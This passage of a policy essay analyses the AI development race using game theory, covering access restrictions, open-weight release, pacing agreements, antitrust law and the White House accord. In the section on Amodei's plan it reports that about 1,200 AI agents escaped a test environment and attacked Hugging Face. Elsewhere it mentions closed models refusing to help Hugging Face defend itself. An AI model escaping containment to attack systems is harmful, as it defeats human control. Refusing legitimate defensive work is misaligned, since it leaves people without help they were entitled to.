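The only company with a dangerous capability can restrict access to it without losing customers to an equivalent product. Once a rival has a similar model, each company's best choice depends on what the other does. If the rival releases its model without safeguards, attackers can use that one, and a company that still restricts access loses sales without protecting many people. If the rival also restricts access, the company may prefer to do the same, provided it fears lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than it wants the extra revenue. This is a stag hunt, in which restriction can last but can also collapse once one company abandons it.

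In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI at first released GPT-6 Astra only to a limited set of users, after pausing its training for just over two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Google also restricted access to Carbon, but only briefly. These cases show that competitors can restrict access at the same time, but not that any of them would keep doing so for months while another sold its model without restrictions.

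Anthropic's November pause is a harder test. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, so customers who wanted something newer than Anthropic's existing models could use Google's. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had also gone public eleven days before the announcement, which adds pressure from investors to resume releases.

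Restricting use may not affect the race to develop AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In the post announcing Carbon's restricted release, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also wrote that the model "shows the pace at which we’re pushing the frontier", as quoted in The Indian Express's *What is Gemini 4 Carbon*.

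A model closed to outsiders may even speed up development if its owner uses it to build the next one. Freedom Bunker reported that Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Anthropic now makes its researchers wait 14 days before they use a newly trained frontier model to help develop future ones, except for safety work. Unlike a restriction on customers, this rule limits a way of accelerating the race, though two weeks is a short wait. Keeping a model inside the company can also hide its capabilities from rivals, who then have to guess how fast they need to go.

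### Who decides, and who is left out

Access control gives power to whoever grants access. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, objected that rules aimed at frontier developers let incumbents "close the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. An established company does have an interest in rules that newcomers cannot afford to meet. Its own restrictions are better evidence of sincerity when they cost it money, as Anthropic's pause does, but even costly restrictions can keep competitors out.

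Project Glasswing raises a similar problem because several of its partners compete with one another, and Tech Jack Solutions asked who governs such a coalition. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually take over the work. It could set common terms for admission. Without it, a company decides which organisations to trust with its model, some of which are its customers or competitors.

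Vetting also favours large organisations. Google's programme is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms. Anthropic had admitted roughly 200 organisations by June, although it expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. It says it chose partners whose software many others rely on, and estimates that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good defence for shared software, because a repaired operating system protects its users whether or not they have access to the model. But a small hospital with flaws in its own systems gets much less help.

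Shorter restrictions reduce the inequality, but they also reduce the protection. When Google opened Carbon to the public after 13 days, smaller organisations gained access to a strong defensive tool, but the selected teams lost most of their head start. If its safeguards hold, a company can reduce this trade-off by offering everyone a safeguarded version and vetted defenders a less restricted one.

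Foreign governments may worry more about being attacked than about whether access is fair. A model that finds flaws in every major operating system is useful to an intelligence agency, and Anthropic had discussed the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos Preview with American officials. A government without access might conclude that it needs its own version quickly. Anthropic plans to give more overseas organisations access, but this would do little to reassure China unless they included Chinese defenders.

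## Open release of models

Open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights, is the opposite of access control. Its supporters expect it to spread the benefits of AI, stop a few companies from controlling the technology, and let outsiders check models for flaws. Its effect on the race is harder to judge, because it makes winning less valuable but also gives a careful leader less time before rivals catch up.

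### The case for openness

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a powerful model whose weights it promised to publish. Within a week the White House was hinting at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the weekend, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk.

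One signatory was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. That month, in Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini's podcast *Ben Horowitz: The Fight Over Open Source AI* (2026), the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz called open models critical for security, innovation and competition, and worried that a handful of laboratories could dominate the industry. His firm invests in technology start-ups, many of which would gain from cheap models that they can modify. Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026) judged that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all probably expect open models to increase demand.

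His colleagues Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) set out the argument in more detail in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*. They cite research estimating that switching from closed to open models would have cut average prices by more than 70 percent in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. On safety, they want governments to consider only "marginal risk", the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what closed models already allow. A US government review took this approach in 2024 and recommended monitoring open models without restricting them, but the models it assessed were much weaker than today's.

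A person can favour open models and still want the most advanced ones to improve more slowly. Responding to Amodei's September essay, for example, Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors for the leading developers but added that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", The Indian Express reported. He also wanted companies to be able to build their own knowledge into weights they control.

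An attack on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, illustrates the security argument. According to @IT, the company asked closed models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse. It then defended itself with GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai).

Outside scrutiny is a weaker argument for open release than the word "open" suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which advocates open models, found that none of 16 notable releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can test these models thoroughly, but they cannot check what the developers trained them on.

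### What a developer can be open about

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined how openness would affect a race to superintelligence. He focused mainly on published algorithms and source code. If every team has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more teams stay close to the front.

In a close race, the leader can't pause for safety work without losing the lead. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six more months of safety work after it is otherwise finished. A developer with a one-year lead could do that work and still be first, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind someone less careful. Similarly, only a developer with a large lead could adopt a safety measure that makes its system run a hundred times slower and stay ahead.

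Openness can also make developers less eager to win. Those who expect to share fully in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety, and should find it easier to cooperate. But they have to believe the sharing will continue. Bostrom points out that a developer could publish everything now and stop when the technology becomes dangerous, which would keep the race from being close at the end. Rivals who knew it could stop would have no assurance of a share. Publishing weights gives rivals more assurance, since nobody can take the weights back, but it guarantees access only to that one model.

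Bostrom reached different conclusions about different kinds of openness. The table's entry on weights extends his reasoning to the release of model weights, which he did not discuss separately.

| What a developer shares | What rivals gain | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A finished model to run, modify and learn from | Smaller prize, smaller lead |
| Science and source code | Help in building their own models | Smaller lead |
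| Safety methods | Ways to test and control their models | Cheaper caution, if the methods reveal little else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | A clearer view of what is coming | Mixed: better preparation, but perhaps more racing |
| Goals and governance | Evidence of what the winner would do | Less fear of losing |

He thought openness about safety methods was clearly good and openness about goals was generally welcome. He worried mainly about sharing science and code in the final stages of the race. Sharing them earlier does less harm because the knowledge would probably have spread before the final stages anyway. A company can therefore publish its safety research while keeping its weights private, or publish its weights while keeping secret how it will build its next model.

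### A smaller prize and a smaller lead

Open release reduces what a developer can earn from a model because almost any cloud company can sell the same model. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* gave the example of DeepSeek, which charged $0.28 per million tokens (fragments of text) for one of its open models, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. Chinese models' share of the text that companies processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, rose from 4.5 percent in early 2025 to 63 percent in July 2026, according to figures in @IT. That share measures volume rather than revenue, however, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* noted that closed providers took 96 percent of the money spent on models there between May and September 2025.

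RAND's formula shows how the effects of a smaller prize and a smaller lead can offset each other. In the original example, racing alone gains a developer 16, more than the shared loss of 12. Suppose open release lowers the payoff for winning from 100 to 80 and raises the payoff for coming second from 20 to 40. The gain falls to 0.2 × 40 = 8, and racing is no longer dominant. But if the developers are now so close that a little extra speed usually decides the race, a cautious developer's chance of beating a racer might fall from 30 to 15 percent. The gain is then 0.35 × 40 = 14, which makes racing dominant again.

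Lower profits may not slow companies down. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model respond to percentage changes in profit, so halving all profits would not change their choices. If free copies wiped out the profits from every AI model more than a few months old, a closed developer would have more reason to stay ahead.

The prize in Aschenbrenner's race between states is military power, and open release does little to reduce that prize. If a lead of a few months were enough to overpower every rival, a free copy three months later would come too late to protect a state that had lost the lead. Open release therefore has a better chance of encouraging restraint between companies than between states.

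Open release also lets new competitors start from an existing model instead of paying to train one, so a slowdown would have to include more developers. The computing power needed to run large models limits this effect. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for running it has at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Mozilla described such models as open but said most people who hold them cannot run them. Both start-ups and criminals can, however, rent the chips instead of buying them.

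### When everyone has the model

The British government's AI Security Institute called open-weight models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", as quoted in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines, where nobody can monitor them. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model can withdraw the model or block some requests, but after an open release it can only warn people.

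Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, demonstrated one form of misuse in October. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim. A capable model therefore makes it riskier to publish fixes early, which is also a form of openness.

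The danger grows with the number of people who hold a model. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of a catastrophe within a year is then about 1 percent with ten holders and 63 percent with a thousand. Bostrom makes the same point about technologies that favour attackers, such as a cheap engineered microbe that is very costly to defend against.

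Supporters of openness reply that if many people had AI systems, the systems would keep one another in check. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015. The argument holds if defence is at least as easy as attack, and Hugging Face's experience suggests that this may sometimes be true in cybersecurity. But Bostrom argues that systems built from the same code may share a flaw, so they could fail together instead of restraining one another.

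Whether open release does more good than harm therefore depends on the main danger. If the danger is the race to be first, or one group winning everything, open release helps by shrinking the prize and widening access, but hurts by narrowing the lead. If the danger is that anyone who holds the model could cause a catastrophe, open release makes matters worse even if it makes the race less intense. The answer can differ between models, so *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each one by how safe it has proved to be. It found that developers have no common standard for making that decision.

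### Why companies give models away

Training a leading model is expensive, so a company needs a reason to publish the weights. One reason is to help sell its other products. According to @IT, IBM's open models help it sell consulting and software, Nvidia's help it sell chips, and Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their clouds. Nvidia's agreement in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion fits this strategy. Amazon, which has a large cloud business, released its Ergo model openly on 1 December.

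A company that is behind also loses little by giving its model away, because few customers would pay much for it while better ones are on sale. It gains users and a reputation, and every customer who switches leaves the leaders with less money for their next model. State support lowers the cost further. China backs several open developers, partly through a national fund of about $8 billion.

These reasons weaken as a model becomes good enough to sell. Meta published its Llama models but kept its newer Muse Spark closed. Moonshot attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max while leaving a small version free. Developers are also waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, and @IT reports that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews to commercial concerns.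 OpenAI, by contrast, closed its models after GPT-2 but released the open model gpt-oss in 2025, when its best models were well ahead of it. Companies seem most willing to release models that are not their main source of income.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, and at the end of 2026 they trail the best closed ones by roughly three to seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

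| Measured by | Ability | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Overall | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
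| Raschka | Overall | December 2026 | 3 months |

Some of the differences come from the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. This suggests that public scores overstate how well open models compare with closed ones. In July, thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind in practice, and added that "the months are denser now", since each one brings more progress than it used to. Closed developers may also have better unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger.

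### How long could closed developers pause?

Closed developers' lead over open models limits how much progress they can give up before open models catch up. Suppose the lead is four months and both groups normally advance at the same speed. If closed developers stopped, open models would catch up in four months. If they slowed to half speed, open models would take eight months, during which closed developers would make four months' worth of progress. Either way, they could delay the next dangerous capability by only four months before losing the lead. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within that limit, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants would exceed it unless open developers slowed down too.

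Open models may be less than four months behind closed ones. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, a gap that open models would close in about 3.1 months if they kept up their pace and closed models stopped improving.

But the followers might slow down if the leaders paused. Thezvi thinks Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, though this explains only some of its ability. If the leaders released nothing new, developers like Moonshot would soon have nothing better to copy. If that halved the followers' speed, leaders with a four-month lead could pause for eight months before the followers caught up.

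The limit is also tighter for developers that are not in front. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of those from SpaceXAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Those three had no lead over open models to use up during a pause. Google has since moved back ahead with Gemini 4.

Losing the lead matters less if the followers also slow down, as they do in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy. Rendall and colleagues' view that China is not bent on reaching superintelligence first gives some hope that they would. But Moonshot has told investors that it plans to sell shares in Hong Kong, and a company that overtook Anthropic and OpenAI during a pause would own the best model in the world. It would have strong commercial reasons to keep developing and to stop publishing its weights.

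## Joint rules among companies and national regulation

Unlike restricting access or publishing weights, a rule that slows all companies at once could stop one from using another's pause to overtake it. The companies could agree on such a rule, or a government could impose it. The rule might make racing less profitable, for example by fining companies that build too fast or blocking their models. It might also reassure each company that the others are holding back.

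### What a rule does to the payoffs

In RAND's example with a shared cost of 12, each player gets 60 if both pace, 64 for racing alone, 32 for pacing alone and 48 if both race. If the players are companies and a regulator fines any company that races, a fine above 4 makes joint pacing an equilibrium, because racing alone then yields less than 60. A company that expects its rival to race will still race and pay the fine, unless the fine is above 16. A fine between 4 and 16 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a larger one makes pacing dominant. If the regulator catches only one breach in four, the fines have to be four times as large.

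Fines and trust can partly replace each other. At a shared cost of 20, the game is already a stag hunt, but a company will slow down only if it is at least 80 percent confident that its rival will too. A fine of 8 lowers that threshold to 40 percent.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give the general condition. They define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, so companies that cooperate still compete in other ways. A company that puts the chance of its rival cooperating at *p* should cooperate if

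*p*R + (1 − *p*)S > *p*T + (1 − *p*)P.

Cooperation becomes more attractive when trust (*p*) rises, when the payoff for joint caution (R) or unreciprocated caution (S) rises, or when the payoff for lone recklessness (T) or joint recklessness (P) falls. Fines and liability lower T and P. Customers who pay more for safe products raise R and S. Askell and colleagues think these pressures explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They expect the pressures to be weaker in AI, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and much of the harm may fall on people other than the customers.

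Companies can also reward and punish one another. Amodei relies on rewards for what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Thezvi suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job. This kind of reward also works better for practices that barely slow a company, such as publishing risk reports, than for a deliberate slowdown. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the whole field.

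Punishment is harder to organise without a government. If companies respond to a breach by racing, as in the grim trigger strategy, they bring back the danger for everyone. They could instead refuse to supply the offender with chips or cloud services, but each supplier would lose a customer and would prefer that another company did it. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of self-regulation and describe the nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, as more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, monitors the nuclear scheme and can impose meaningful sanctions.

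### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei called for a slowdown in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI had lost control of a large group of AI agents. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a legal guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped a closed test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

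Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access to a company as its employees. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, which a company can do without consulting its competitors. The evaluators' reports could later help rivals trust a company's promises about speed.

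In the next step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. As an example of such a limit, Holland & Knight suggest that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer went further. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had already proposed that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei's last step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

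He considered regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. But he expected legislation to take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

His main rivals replied quickly. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reposted an interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release. Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward" and linked it to the standards body he had proposed in July. Three days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*).

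If racing were a dominant strategy for OpenAI, the company would have no financial reason to keep Altman's promise to slow down. The promise is therefore some evidence against dominance, but not much, since a company gives up nothing until it acts on such a promise.

### Why companies may need permission

In a price war, companies undercut one another until they all earn less. Askell and colleagues point out that this collective action problem benefits customers, and that antitrust law exists to preserve this kind of competition. A race in which companies cut back on safety is also a collective action problem, but it harms the public. An agreement to end such a race can still look like collusion, because competitors would be jointly holding back their products.

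Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. If courts saw its only purpose as limiting production, it would be automatically illegal, and a safety motive would probably not save it. If it formed part of a legitimate collaboration, courts would weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to fund safety research together, with each company setting its own timetable, would therefore be much easier to defend in court than a promise to slow down together, but it would not restrain the race.

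Amodei wanted the government to mediate or to waive antitrust restrictions. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), a waiver would let competing companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's answer. Public promises can reassure rivals, but plaintiffs can also cite them as evidence of a conspiracy.

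OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed Bloomberg's view that the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation, not a broader agreement to slow development. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, since they were describing different kinds of cooperation. An American waiver would not settle the matter abroad, either. Constantin (2026) noted in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that in Europe, companies have nobody to ask for one.

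### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four main commitments in the one-page document.

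- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and has controls to keep them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and receives the auditors' reports.

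The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law. For now it is voluntary, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

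The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI and has no penalties, so it resembles the chemical industry's programme more than the nuclear industry's. At the same event, Trump said of the competition, "you're probably not going to have a second place". A company that believed him would see a very large prize for winning, and the accord would give it no reason to slow down.

### How much of the race is a contest for the prize?

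*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares such measures with a binding limit on speed, using a model in which three identical labs each put a fixed share of their computing power into capability research. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first labs to finish have better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three.

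Gan takes the starting numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Labs that devote half of their computing power to capability research finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe along the way. Slower research lowers the danger because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Gan uses the term "value of a month" for the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard.

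Suppose one lab considers waiting another month. The delay reduces its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because profits arrive later, and by another 2.5 percent because rivals become more likely to win the prize. Waiting removes danger only from the lab's own research, which accounts for a third of the industry's total. The lab will therefore wait only if the value of a month is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

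A common rule delays all three labs, so no lab's odds of winning change and hazard falls across the industry. The labs then gain from another month of delay whenever its value exceeds 0.25 percent. For a lab that delays alone, the threshold is 8.3 percent, which Gan divides into 0.25 points for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard the lab imposes on the others, and 7.5 for competition with them.

| Situation | Computing power used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
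|---|---|---|---|
| All three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The research shares fall so much because the labs' computing power doubles every six months. Halving research from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of the period by only about four months. Few people would accept a rule that almost stopped capability research for years, so the last row is more relevant to policy. A 12-month delay is at the lower end of the extra "year or two" that Amodei wants, and in this example it would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

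Making the prize independent of speed lowers the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule achieves. If each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 percent, and making the prize independent of speed would then account for only 27 of the 69 points. The order matters because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference.

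That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would put half of their computing power into research; he did not measure how much speed matters to real companies. If the danger at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent. If the danger is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes the labs put half of their computing power into research. Surveys of AI researchers give lower median estimates, which Gan puts at 5 to 10 percent, but they do not assume such a rapid advance.

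If one lab adopts the common rule alone, its rivals reduce their research only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three labs. If all three only promised to follow the rule, each would gain by speeding up again, so T exceeds R in the notation of the two-by-two game.

Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up. Audits might lead companies to put more into safety, but the labs in the model respond to safer technology by racing faster. If each lab raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, it would also raise the share for capability research to 75 percent. The risk would fall to about 54 percent, a large improvement for a measure without a speed limit, but the same safety share under a common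 rule would leave a risk of 4 percent. The model cannot show whether the accord's audits would produce any such increase in safety work.

Gan's conclusion that a voluntary promise would fail also depends on the assumption that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so the others cannot respond to a breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, allowing firms to respond turned a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which pacing could last. A voluntary limit might therefore survive among companies that could watch one another closely.

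Gan finds another way to reach the same pace. If every lab immediately published all its capability findings, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would bring them all closer to the same danger. In practice, labs make open releases late and keep much of their research private, so these releases remove only part of the incentive to race.

### From voluntary steps to law

Amodei's November essay goes further than the accord by proposing five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarise them from opposite political sides.

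- Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, not only before they release it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models and can block their release, training or internal use.
- Independent evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access.
- Companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before they use a new frontier model to develop more capable ones.
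- Companies meet set safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

Unlike the accord, the last two would limit speed directly. Anthropic's waiting period is only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a longer delay if its competitors had to accept it too, as a company in a stag hunt would. Or the company may just find it easier to recommend a delay than to undergo one.

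Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Thezvi agrees with both points but doubts the rules would have much force, because a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. He accuses Anthropic of already writing one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually follows. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reported that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had worked with employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October. Thezvi thinks the companies have not delivered the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

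Members of Congress have proposed laws of very different strength. In September, OpenAI supported a federal framework from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and was open to a Senate plan that would require safeguards and give the government a role in testing. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would help companies reach a common view of the danger, but it would not help them agree on a slower pace. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress makes legislation more likely, though Trump could veto it.

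### The charge that pacing is a cartel

The American Conservative shares start-up founder Le Pogam's worry that rules for frontier developers would shut out newcomers, and argues that Amodei's plan would create a cartel. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers had a related complaint in August, when the government was working out rules privately with the largest companies.

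Game theory does not rule out this suspicion. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, companies prefer joint restraint to a joint race, and the payoffs do not show whether they want to avoid a catastrophe or to spend less on competing. It matters more what they agree to limit. A classic cartel sells less in order to charge more. In Gan's model, a limit on research leaves more computing power for serving customers, who get more use of the current models but wait longer for better ones. Gan thinks this supports treating a research limit differently from an agreement on prices or output, but adds that it does not prove an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

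The American Conservative also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR, which claims to take no money from AI companies, receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Hot Air claims that Anthropic and people close to it control the institutions that would do the evaluating. Shared funders and a marriage do not establish control, but embedded evaluators are supposed to reassure competitors, and a favourable report from METR will do little to reassure a competitor that considers it too close to Anthropic.

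The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a regulatory proposal from June in which Anthropic had answered some of these objections. The rules would apply only to developers above certain size thresholds, which would spare most start-ups. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for its fees has a reason to please it.

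The thresholds are harder to get right. Anthropic would first base them on how much computing power a developer uses and later on what its models can do, because dangerous models will probably become cheaper to build. A threshold based on computing power could miss a small company with a dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that company, but the company would then have to pay for compliance just as it became a serious competitor. Public funding for evaluations could reduce that burden without exempting the company.

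### When a common rule would hold

A rule works best when it covers every developer that could win. Suppose one of the two players in RAND's model is outside the rule and races. As before, only a fine above 16 would stop the other from racing. Such a fine would leave that company worse off without making anyone safer, because one racer creates as much danger as two in the model. The company would have good reason to lobby for repeal. An American law could cover Microsoft and Amazon, which stayed out of the accord, but it could not hold Chinese developers to the same pace.

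Regulators also have to detect a breach before the lab benefits from it. If all three labs in Gan's model obey the rule, each has a one in three chance of winning the prize. A secret six-month lead would raise a lab's chance to about 44 percent, and a year's lead would raise it to 55 percent. Evaluators who visited only before a release might miss most of that lead, which is a reason to have them inside the company during training.

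To deter racing, a penalty has to exceed the expected gain, and for a prize worth trillions of dollars, a large enough fine might be more than the company could pay. A regulator could instead remove the gain by blocking the model. But blocking only sales would leave a loophole, since the company could still use the model privately to build the next one. Amodei's proposal to let the government also block training and internal use would close that loophole if inspectors could find out what the company was running.

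## Agreements and deterrence between states

A regulator can fine a company or block its model, but no authority can do the same to the United States or China. An agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state does better by complying than by cheating, given how the other will respond. A state may comply because it fears a disaster more than defeat, because cheating would end a benefit the other side provides, or because the other side would otherwise sabotage its AI projects.

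### When a state takes the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states would deploy a dangerous technology before learning to use it safely. The model includes no treaties or punishment, so a state waits only if doing so serves its own interests.

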